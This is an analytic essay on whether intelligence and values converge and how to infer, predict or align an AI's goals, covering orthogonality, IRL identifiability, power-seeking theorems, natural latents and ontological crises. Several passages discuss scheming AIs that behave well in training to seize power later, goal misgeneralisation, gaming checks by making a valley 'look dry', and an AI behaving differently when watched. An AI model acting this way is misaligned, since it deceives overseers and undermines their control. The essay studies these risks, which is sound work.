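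A clever agent could reflect on the goal of maximising paperclips and still keep it. Yudkowsky explains why with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, because he can foresee that people would then die. A paperclip maximiser would likewise judge any change to its goals by how many paperclips would result, and reject most changes.

Yudkowsky also notes that researchers have described ideal agents that work with any utility function, although they need impossible amounts of computing power. Someone who thinks that every AI will end up valuing all sapient life must claim that engineers can make these designs efficient for that goal but not for paperclips. There is no obvious reason to expect this, but nobody has proved that practical designs could work with every goal. Yudkowsky reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is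 a significant probability that only certain goals are stable in powerful, bounded systems that reflect on themselves. Goals friendly to humans might not be among them, so the strong form could be false without AI being any safer.

### Do intelligence and values rise together?

The philosopher Nick Land argues instead that final goals converge as intelligence grows. He starts from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's point that almost any goal gives an agent the same basic drives, to preserve itself, gather resources and become more capable. Bostrom and Yudkowsky regard these drives as means to other ends, while Land thinks they are the only real ends. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack uses capitalism to illustrate the dispute. When maximising resources becomes an end in itself and pushes other human values aside, believers in orthogonality object that people have confused means with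 ends, but Land denies that there was any higher end.

Land argues that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating instrumental ones. That may be true, but values with similar origins can still be very different. Our love of sugar presumably grew out of a need for energy, and a peahen's taste for showy tails probably began as a means to healthy offspring.

Land's more serious argument is that a mind that puts its own intelligence first should outcompete one that holds back for some outside goal. Yudkowsky replies that a paperclip maximiser would also do scientific research if it expected the research to lead to more paperclips, so it need not fall behind an agent that values knowledge for its own sake. Land could answer that the maximiser must eventually spend resources on making paperclips, while its rival keeps growing. That would give the rival an advantage for as long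 as the competition lasted, but an advantage in survival is no reason to think that learning more facts would change the maximiser's values.

In Land's version of the Gandhi example, the pill makes Gandhi far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks that refusing the pill means trusting something above thought, and that nobody can defend this choice without relying on thought. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, objects that Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a safer way to become more intelligent or first working out what it would mean to preserve his values. Someone can also rely on thought without wanting more of it above everything else, just as the keeper relies on a gauge to decide when to open the sluices but cares more about the valley.

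### The obliqueness thesis

In 2024 Jessica Taylor, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, rejected both Land's view and the strong form of orthogonality. Her "obliqueness thesis" is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. She argues that an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that intelligence determines and goals that it doesn't affect.

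Taylor agrees that ideal reasoners can differ in their utility functions and in their priors about claims nobody can test, which counts against Land. Her main argument against strong orthogonality is that real agents aren't ideal reasoners. A hundred yes-or-no facts about a river allow $2^{100}$ combinations (about $10^{30}$), so no agent can work through them one by one to find the best act. A simple agent makes do with habits and rough preferences, which may not match any utility function. Only very intelligent agents come close to having consistent probabilities and utilities, partly because others can exploit agents that don't. So the coherence of an agent's values can't easily vary independently of its intelligence.

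Suppose a novice keeper prefers a dry valley to a damp one, a damp valley to a flooded one, and a flooded valley to a dry one. Someone could take the keeper through the same three swaps forever, charging a small fee for each. A cleverer keeper would notice and give up one of the preferences. Giving up "flooded over dry" makes a dry valley the best of the three, but giving up "dry over damp" makes it the worst. Thinking harder therefore changes the keeper's values without determining what they become, as Taylor says. A defender of orthogonality can reply that coherence restricts only the form of an agent's preferences, and that a highly intelligent agent could still have any of the six strict rankings of the three valleys.

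Taylor also takes the strong form to imply something about the length of programs:

$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + c,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest description and $c$ is a constant. This fails if a goal can reuse concepts the agent already has. Describing a dry valley might take 10,000 bits from scratch, but only 50 for an agent whose world model already includes valleys and water. Some goals would then go much more naturally with some minds than with others. This is a good reason to expect intelligence and goals to be correlated among the agents that people or evolution produce. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's version, which is about how hard a goal is to pursue and not how long it takes to describe.

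A related problem is that an agent's goals concern things it takes to exist, and a better theory of the world may not include those things. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to carry the old goals over, and expects any translation to distort them. Dai replied that a general method might exist, and that the failure to find one so far is very weak evidence that it doesn't. Taylor answered that new theories in physics have seldom preserved the structure of the old ones exactly, so someone would have to choose how to distort the goals, and that choice would express a preference.

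Intelligence doesn't fix all beliefs, either. Taylor points to logical inductors, which can disagree forever about undecidable statements while still adjusting those beliefs to fit their other beliefs. One reader objected that the strong form already allows for this, because a goal that depends on an undecidable statement is less tractable.

Taylor's evidence about people is suggestive but hard to interpret. People who think a lot about personal identity are more likely to stop caring whether a copy of them would contain the same atoms. Taylor doubts we can describe this as learning new facts while wanting the same things. But these people may always have wanted to survive and been wrong about what survival required, or people who enjoy such questions may have had unusual values from the start.

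Dai mainly objects that if superintelligent agents can end up with different values, it matters as much as ever which ones. Taylor thinks it matters somewhat less, because nobody could pass on exactly the values they have now. She guessed that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, which is almost Land's view, and another reader suggested 60. Taylor admitted that it wasn't clear what the number would measure, and until it is, the thesis rules out only the two extremes.

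### Companions in guilt

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, if it is a fact that flooding the valley is wrong, two agents who agree on every fact must agree on that one too. In *The normative web*, Cuneo (2007) argues that there are moral facts by comparing them with epistemic facts, which concern our reasons for belief. He claims that the two kinds are so alike that if moral facts don't exist, epistemic facts don't either. Since epistemic facts do exist, he concludes that moral facts do too. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument because it defends moral facts by arguing that rejecting them would also mean rejecting epistemic facts.

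Many critics of morality are suspicious of its claim to have authority over people whatever they want, and think that nothing in the world could have such authority. Yet evidence seems to have it. In Thomas Kelly's example, evidence about how a film ends gives him reason to believe it ends that way, even though he didn't want to know. In the 3:16 AM interview *Normative Webs, Thomas Reid and Liturgy*, Cuneo says that denying epistemic facts has a very serious consequence, since no belief could then be irrational or justified. That would presumably include the belief that there are no epistemic facts.

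Chris Heathwood thinks the comparison fails because we can reduce epistemic facts to facts of another kind, but can't do this with moral facts. His test comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. If someone defines "good" as "pleasant", we can still sensibly ask whether pleasant things are good, so the definition seems to have left something out. But once we know that the gauge makes a rise very probable, there seems to be little left to ask about whether it gives us reason to expect one. *Defending the Moral\Epistemic Parity* replies that realists need not choose between Cuneo's argument and Moore's.

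Earlier results about priors also raise a problem for Heathwood's reduction. After 999 rises, the probability of another depends on a prior, and the keeper and the saboteur have different priors. If facts about reasons are facts about probability, we need to know whose probability. Answering "the probability given the right prior" may bring back the kind of normative fact that the reduction was supposed to remove.

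Sharon Street agrees with Cuneo that moral and epistemic reasons are alike but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that evolution shaped our values through their effects on survival and reproduction, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if this had led us to moral truths that are independent of us. In her view, reasons for action and reasons for belief both depend on the attitudes of the person who has them. Cuneo's argument can't persuade someone who accepts this about both.

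Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, argues that nobody can coherently deny that evidence gives us reasons regardless of what we want. He compares the denial to Moore's example, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". This sentence is absurd to assert but can be true, because it often rains when people don't believe it is raining. So the comparison may show only that we can't sincerely deny such reasons, not that they exist.

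Epistemic norms may be escapable in a way that moral norms are not. Some philosophers think that epistemic norms are constitutive of belief, as the rules of chess are constitutive of chess. Hanson, in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, argues that a hallmark of such norms is that one can escape their jurisdiction. The rules of chess don't apply to someone who isn't playing, and norms of belief could likewise apply only to agents that have beliefs. Moral norms are harder to escape, since a saboteur who causes a flood usually can't excuse it by declining to take part in morality. If this is right, almost every capable agent is subject to epistemic norms because it can't achieve much without beliefs, but that doesn't show whether it is subject to moral norms.

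### What failed predictions enforce

A saboteur who ignores the river gauge will make bad forecasts, lose bets and jam the sluices on the wrong night, but ignoring the norm against flooding people's homes won't make their forecasts any worse. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a paperclip maximiser that can predict with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about right and wrong, yet isn't motivated by it. Even if the maximiser doesn't truly understand morality, this wouldn't cause it to make any false predictions.

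Capable learners might share many epistemic norms without sharing moral ones, because failed predictions expose bad forecasts whatever the learner values. But failed predictions enforce only some epistemic norms. They can't correct a belief about ravens that nobody will ever see, or an expectation about night 1,000 until that night arrives. People also enforce some moral norms, such as by punishing those who flood their homes, but this depends on what the neighbours value and how strong they are. A saboteur powerful enough to ignore the neighbours would escape punishment, but that power wouldn't make a bad forecast accurate.

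Cuneo could reply that a norm can bind people who will never suffer for breaking it. This seems right, but then the companions-in-guilt argument is about what agents have reason to do, whereas failed predictions help explain what successful agents will be like. Learners that ignore the gauge do badly whether or not there are epistemic facts in Cuneo's sense.

To infer shared goals from moral facts, a realist needs another premise, that anyone who knows what is right is thereby motivated to do it. Yudkowsky calls this "universalist moral internalism". Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true even if this premise is, because an agent might plan well while lacking an ability needed to fully grasp moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday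 over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at predicting what each choice would feel like and getting the one he prefers.

### Two agents who agree on every fact

These positions lead to different predictions about a keeper and a saboteur who have learned everything there is to know and agree about all of it.

| Position | What the keeper and the saboteur want |
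|---|---|
| Orthogonality, Bostrom's form | They may still want opposite things |
| Orthogonality, strong form | They may still want opposite things, and neither goal makes its owner worse at planning |
| Land | Both put their own intelligence first, and the valley hardly matters to them |
| Obliqueness | Both have probably changed their goals along the way, but not to the same one |
| Moral realism with universalist internalism | Both are motivated to do what is right about the valley |
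| Moral realism without it | They agree about whether flooding is wrong, but the saboteur may want it anyway |
| Street | They may want opposite things without either being mistaken |

Land's and Taylor's predictions depend on how intelligent the agents had to become to learn all these facts. Two agents of ordinary intelligence could agree on all the relevant facts about one valley, and neither view implies that their goals would have changed much.

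An experiment might help decide between some of these positions. Suppose researchers gave several agents different goals and made them much more capable, without human text to copy values from and without rewarding any change of goal. The agents' behavior once they had plenty of resources and no rivals would be more informative than their early behavior, because gathering resources and knowledge is useful for almost any goal. Land would expect them to go on increasing their intelligence, Yudkowsky would expect them to pursue their original goals, and Taylor would expect their goals to have changed in different directions. But no such experiment could decide between Street and a realist who rejects internalism. Both allow that a saboteur who knows everything might still flood the valley, and they disagree only about whether that would be a mistake.

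## Does a shared picture of the world help to predict or align an AI's goals?

Two agents who agree on every fact may still want opposite things. But knowing what an agent believes, or how it learns, could help us work out what it wants, predict what it will do, or give it a goal we would endorse. Each use depends on a different kind of convergence, and some uses are much more promising than others.

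### Reading goals from behaviour

Suppose a stranger opens the sluices whenever the gauge shows the river rising, and the valley stays dry. The obvious explanation is that the stranger wants the valley dry and knows how to keep it that way. Inverse reinforcement learning automates this type of inference. A program observes an agent's actions and tries to recover the agent's reward function, which assigns a reward to each action in each state.

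Watching an agent in a single environment is seldom enough to identify its goals, even if it always acts optimally. For example, a sluice keeper and a saboteur behave identically if the sluices are rusted shut. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who can choose how the environment responds to actions needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that choose somewhat randomly but favour better actions. Watching such an agent with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, reveals its reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*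 (2022) adds a simple check of whether a given set of environments is different enough.

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, where a planner is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, a complete plan of what to do in every state. The observer sees only the policy, $p(R)$. Every planner has an opposite, $-p$, which treats any reward function as $p$ would treat its negative:

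$$(-p)(R) = p(-R), \qquad \text{so} \qquad (-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

So a rational planner with reward $R$ and an anti-rational planner with reward $-R$ do the same thing in every state. Other combinations of planner and reward also fit the stranger's behavior.

| Explanation of the stranger | What the stranger values | How the stranger chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Competent keeper | A dry valley | Takes the best action |
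| Perverse saboteur | A flooded valley | Takes the worst action |
| Creature of habit | Nothing | Would do the same whatever the reward |
| Lover of routine | Doing exactly what the stranger does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

One might hope that Occam's razor would pick out the first explanation. But a program that describes the competent keeper needs only two minus signs to describe the perverse saboteur, so the two descriptions are almost equally long. The last two explanations are close to the shortest possible. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the policy, and these two add almost nothing to it. A realistic account of a human being would be longer. It would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity therefore favours the wrong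 answer, at least in any ordinary programming language. (As with Solomonoff's prior, someone could design a language in which the right answer takes a single digit.)

All four explanations predict the same actions, so we can predict what the stranger will do next without knowing which one is right. But a helper needs to know, because one who settled on the second explanation would flood the valley. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if the reward function could be anything, then whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

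Shared epistemic norms would rule out some of these explanations. One is that the stranger wants a flood and believes that opening the sluices will cause one. Any learner who responds sensibly to evidence would have given up that belief after a hundred dry mornings. But a perverse saboteur could know what the sluices do and still choose the action that serves their own goal worst. Ruling that out takes a premise about how agents choose, not how they learn. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone can't supply them. Training can't supply them either, because it rewards behaviour, and an agent pursuing a goal behaves the same way as a saboteur with the opposite goal. The premise still seems reasonable for a capable AI, since part of what we mean by an agent's goal is something the agent tends to bring about. It is less safe for people,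 who make systematic mistakes.

Knowing an agent's beliefs can help to reveal its goals, as an example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is improbable, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that she will lose. Both explanations make her rational, but they give her opposite goals. If we knew that Alice thought she was likely to win, we would know that she wanted the money.

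Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside an agent's algorithm for information about its goals. In their poker example, one version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This approach works only if we can tell what the variables in the algorithm stand for.

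### Dividing a preference into beliefs and values

An observer can fail to separate an agent's beliefs from its values even when the agent's preferences are consistent. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is given that the proposition is true.

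Let $A$ be the proposition that the river stays low tonight and $B$ that it rises. On one account, the keeper gives each a probability of 0.5 and values them at 1 and −1. On another, the keeper gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and values them at 2/3 and −2. We can add a fair coin, unrelated to the river, to compare more complicated pieces of news.

| What the keeper might learn | Value on the first account | Value on the second account |
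|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 | 0.67 |
| $A$, or else $B$ with the coin landing heads | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| $A$ or $B$ (no news) | 0 | 0 |
| $B$, or else $A$ with the coin landing heads | −0.33 | −0.40 |
| $B$ | −1 | −2 |

The order is the same in both columns, and it would be the same for any other news about the river and the coin. If $P$ and $V$ are a proposition's probability and value on the first account, then on the second they are

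$$P' = P\left(1+\frac{V}{2}\right), \qquad V' = \frac{V}{1+V/2}.$$

$V'$ increases whenever $V$ does, as long as $V$ stays above −2, so the ranking can't change. We therefore can't tell from the keeper's preferences whether the keeper expects a flood half the time and dislikes it, or thinks it less likely and dislikes it more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that this is a general feature of Jeffrey's theory. A theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker gives conditions under which preferences fit some pair of probability and value functions, but the same preferences may fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more probable.

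Further assumptions can restore a unique answer. One is that the values have no upper or lower limit. The trick then fails because $1+V/2$ would be negative for some propositions, which would make their probabilities negative. James Joyce instead adds conditions on the agent's judgements about which of two propositions is more probable, and Richard Bradley extends the agent's preferences to conditionals, such as "if the river rises, the dam will hold".

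Leonard Savage's theory gets uniqueness by requiring the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. If the keeper is indifferent between receiving a prize if the river stays low and receiving the same prize if it rises, the keeper must think the two equally probable, provided that the prize is worth the same either way. But the agent also has to rank options that make no sense. In the encyclopedia's example, one outcome is drinking lemonade in hot weather, and the agent must have preferences about an act that produces this outcome when the weather is cold.

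A shared picture of the world offers another solution. If we know independently that the keeper gives a flood a probability of 0.5, the second account is wrong, and the keeper's preferences determine the values except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. We might know this because learners with good records on the same gauge have to make nearly the same forecasts, so our own forecast is a good estimate of the keeper's. This requires only agreement in predictions, the kind of convergence that the strongest theorems support. But this approach doesn't help with matters that the data haven't tested. If an agent refuses to build a house below the dam, it may think a collapse is likely or that a collapse would be terrible, and we can't determine which from records of past river levels.

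Epistemic norms can also exclude some accounts directly. *probability is real and value is complex*, a post on LessWrong, describes a traveller choosing between two paths without knowing which of two equally probable worlds they are in. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The city and the bandits matter more than the village and the swamp, so the traveller goes left. The post then converts this into another account with the same preferences, on which going left is evidence of being in the world with the swamp and lowers the probability of the world with the golden city from 50% to about 25%. Readers can reject this second account if they accept that an uninformed choice of path is no evidence about where the paths lead.

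### Predicting means without knowing ends

We may be able to predict some of an agent's actions without knowing its goal. Controlling the main sluice helps whether you want to keep a valley dry or flood it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's categories of such goals, which include surviving, gathering resources, becoming more capable, keeping one's present goals and developing better technology.

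The best-known formal support comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. The power of a state $s$ is

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big],$$

where $V_R^*(s)$ is the most discounted reward an agent with reward function $R$ can get from $s$ onwards, $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$ now, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The average is over the reward functions that the agent might have.

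For example, suppose a machine can switch itself off, or keep running and settle permanently in any of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best policy is to keep running. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If action A leads to a region whose possibilities include a relabelled copy of those action B offers, and no other action leads to either region, then at least as many permutations of the rewards favour A as favour B.

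Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves results that don't depend on this model of reward. Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility and draws their utility functions at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. If one option makes available every lottery over outcomes that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If it expands the set of lotteries in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival nearly always meets the first condition, since an agent that survives can usually get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

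Real options rarely include one another so neatly, and having more choices isn't enough to make a random agent more likely to pick an option. Suppose the north gate gives a 1/2 chance of a dry valley, a 1/3 chance of a damp one and a 1/6 chance of a flooded one. The south gate lets you choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with chances, in the same order, of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the north gate's lottery with "dry" and "damp" swapped. Anyone who prefers dry to damp will still take the north gate, and anyone who prefers damp to dry will take the south, so a random agent is equally likely to take either. Tarsney also proves that no convergent notion of power can rank all of an agent's options, though he expects the results to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

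Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of this shows that AI systems will try to disempower humanity. An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. And agents that do pursue power may want only a little of it.

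Thorstad also challenges the counting by replacing "off" with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can move among but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If the machine in the small example can settle in any of ten Dreamland states or three waking ones, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland in ten cases out of thirteen. By the same reasoning, most machines would then choose to count sheep forever. One could reply that a sensible machine would see that the ten states are much alike. Thorstad agrees, but points out that the argument then no longer rests on counting states, which seems right. We can still expect most goals that engineers or training would produce to depend more on what happens in the waking world than on which sheep the machine is counting, but that is a premise about goals and needs its own evidence.

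*The Veto Variable* mentions the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's related criticism that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices and don't guarantee them. It argues that its own case doesn't depend on any distribution over goals, but concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to make a prediction. Training away a tendency to seek power may not be simple either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that developers who penalise the power-seeking they see may end up rewarding an AI for seeking power more discreetly.

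Shared knowledge matters because a saboteur who didn't know what the wheel did would have no reason to seize it. The theorems about world models suggest that agents competent at many goals will know such things. But the more that agents with different goals act alike, the less their actions reveal about those goals. If a keeper and a saboteur would each seize the wheel with probability 0.9, seeing a stranger seize it doesn't change the odds between the two goals. We would learn much more from what the stranger did with the wheel afterwards, but by then it might be too late to take it back.

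### Which goal does training produce?

Thorstad's final objection is that we can learn nothing about an agent from how agents with most permutations of its goal would behave, unless training could easily have produced those permutations instead. So we need to know which goals training tends to produce.

Suppose engineers train an AI to run the sluices and reward it whenever the valley stays dry. Throughout training, a green lamp in the gatehouse is lit exactly when the valley is dry. The AI could learn to pursue either a dry valley or a lit lamp, and it would behave the same way in training. Thorstad describes a real case in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also came to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The training data do not determine the goal, just as three values of a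 function did not determine $f(0)$, so which goal the learner acquires depends on its inductive bias.

Some people have tried to predict an AI's goals by counting the possible ones. *Counting arguments in AI safety* states the general argument that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith has discussed an argument like this about schemers, AIs that behave well during training in order to gain power later for their own purposes. On this argument, most well-behaved AIs would be schemers, because almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to behave well for now, while relatively few goals would make it behave well for the reasons its developers intended.

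Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new cases than succeed, yet networks often learn ones that succeed, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiment with simple functions. Giving every function that fits the data equal weight is therefore a bad way to predict what a network will learn.

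This refutes the simple version of the argument, but it isn't evidence that networks learn the goals we intend. Some critics answered that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years finding methods that make them do so, and nobody has yet done the same for goals. A failure to generalise is also much easier to notice than scheming, because researchers can test a network's predictions on data they held back, while a schemer would pass any test it recognised as a test.

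A more careful argument gives simpler goals more weight, halving a goal's weight with each extra bit needed to describe it. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to describe and a thousand unintended goals fit the training behaviour equally well.

| Length of each unintended goal | Odds, intended against unintended |
|---|---|
| Any length, if all goals have equal weight | 1 to 1,000 |
| 45 bits | About 33 to 1 |
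| 40 bits | About 1 to 1 |
| 32 bits | 1 to 250 |

A bias towards simplicity can therefore favour either side. Some people argue that it favours schemers because almost any goal would do for a schemer, so training can settle on a very simple one. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. They also doubt that a network contains a goal as a separate part whose length we could measure. Both objections have merit. As Taylor pointed out, a goal can reuse concepts that an agent already has, so "lit lamp" and "dry valley" might both be very short to specify.

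Neither argument can replace evidence about the bias of real training methods. If networks of one kind share a bias, we could learn something about all of them by experimenting on a few. Engineers could train a hundred sluice-keeping AIs from different random starting points and then cut the wire to the lamp. If nearly all of them continued to keep the valley dry, the bias would be strong and, in this case, helpful. If half of them tried to mend the lamp, the goal would depend on chance differences in training, and we could infer little about one AI from another.

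Thorstad expects the problem to shrink as systems train in a wider range of environments. That is plausible for lamps, because varied training will include some broken ones, but less plausible for goals that training can't separate. If people check the valley in every training case and reward what they see, "keep the valley dry" and "make the valley look dry to whoever checks" earn the same reward, however varied the cases are.

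### Concepts that translate

We could avoid some of this uncertainty if we could find a concept such as "dry valley" inside an AI and direct the AI towards it. But an AI might use quite different concepts to make the same predictions as we do. Experiments have found only a coarse similarity between the representations of vision and language models, which does not guarantee that the models share any particular concept.

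In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that translation is possible under certain conditions. They consider two Bayesian agents that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the two parts with a latent variable, which it doesn't observe directly.

Suppose that on any given day the main sluice is either open or shut all day. The keeper watches the water downstream, and $X_1$ is the morning's readings and $X_2$ the afternoon's. The keeper's latent variable, $\Lambda$, is whether the sluice is open. It has two properties:

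- **Mediation.** Once you know $\Lambda$, the morning's readings tell you nothing more about the afternoon's. Formally, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy.** You can work out $\Lambda$ from the morning's readings alone, and also from the afternoon's alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. They prove that if the keeper's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable the saboteur could use to explain the same connection. For example, the saboteur might track both the sluice and the name of the person on duty. That is more than the keeper tracks, but anyone who knows the saboteur's variable can tell whether the sluice is open.

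The reason is that the morning's readings and the afternoon's each determine $\Lambda$, so it is part of the information they share. The saboteur's variable satisfies mediation, so it accounts for everything they share and must determine $\Lambda$ too. Conversely, a variable that is guaranteed to translate must satisfy redundancy, which means it can be recovered from either set of readings alone. This is because the saboteur could use either set as its latent variable and still satisfy mediation. If both agents use natural latents, each variable determines the other, so the agents have the same concept even if they name it differently.

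The theorem allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, tossed in two batches of 1,000. Each batch has a median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The two medians are nearly always the same, and seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has on average at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, compared with one bit for the toss of a fair coin. Temperature is a more useful example. You can work out the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from any moderately large chunk of it, and once you know the temperature, distant chunks give you almost no further information about each other.

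This is a step from agreement in predictions to agreement in concepts, but it has large gaps. The agents must already agree in their predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and on how to divide the world into those parts. A natural latent may not exist, because each part must determine the value of some common quantity, and the parts must be otherwise unrelated. And knowing that a translation exists isn't enough to find it inside a large neural network.

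Many of the concepts in human values may not satisfy the conditions for a natural latent. Whether a valley is dry may satisfy them, since a photograph of any one of its fields would show it. But whether two farms have a fair share of the water depends on what both of them get, so neither farm's records alone would settle it. We could instead take two villagers' opinions as the observables, since either villager could probably tell us whether the division was fair. The natural latent would then be whatever makes the villagers call a division fair, and clever advertising might change that without making the division any fairer.

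### When the concepts change

An AI may also change its own concepts after its developers have given it a goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model of the world. Suppose an agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The new model is more accurate, but the agent can't use it to evaluate anything because its goal is still defined in terms of the old one.

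An agent's goal could be defined by its sensory inputs, which don't change when its model of the world does. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we care about the world, and an agent with such a goal might manipulate its inputs instead. He proposes translating the goal from the old model into the new one. If $U$ assigns utilities to the states of the old model, and $\phi$ maps each state of the new model to the old states it most resembles, then the agent can value a new state $s$ at the expected value of $U(\phi(s))$. He chooses $\phi$ and a map in the other direction so that each model can be used to reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

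His test case is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. A search program found this translation:

| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent should therefore go to cell 5, as most people would expect. If it had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would have sent it to cell 4, because both cells are one step from the right-hand end. Someone who thought of the third cell as two steps from the left-hand end would have sent it to cell 3. The facts about the corridor don't determine which choice is right. De Blanc's search also found several local optima, so two agents with the same old goal and the same new model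 could end up with different goals if they settled on different translations. He describes the method as ad hoc, and notes that it works only for a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones.

Natural latents would help with some of these crises. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about two chunks of gas and explains the connection between them, its variables must determine the temperature, so the agent can keep its old goal even though its old definition of temperature no longer works. The middle of the corridor is harder because the agent can recognize only the two ends, and all the cells between them look the same. A goal is most likely to survive a change of model if it concerns something that several parts of the world reveal independently, but nobody has shown that human values are mostly like this.

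### Representing human values and pursuing them

Even a perfect translation would show only that an AI can represent what people value. Thorstad argues that people who worry about badly specified goals underestimate how well language models understand morality. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

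The answer shows that the model can tell what its instructions left out, which makes some crude mistakes less likely. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do if it could act on its plans, because a saboteur posing as a keeper would also explain convincingly why nobody should flood a valley. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a little more training can make a model behave much worse while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

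The saboteur, who wants the valley to flood, needs the concept of a dry valley as much as the keeper does, to know what to prevent. To find out which of them an AI resembles, engineers could find its internal estimate of tonight's flood risk and raise it artificially. An AI that wanted the valley dry should open the sluices, and one that wanted a flood should leave them shut. If the AI's behavior didn't change, the estimate probably wasn't guiding its decisions. But an AI that wanted a flood and was waiting for a better opportunity to cause one would also open the sluices if it thought the engineers were watching.
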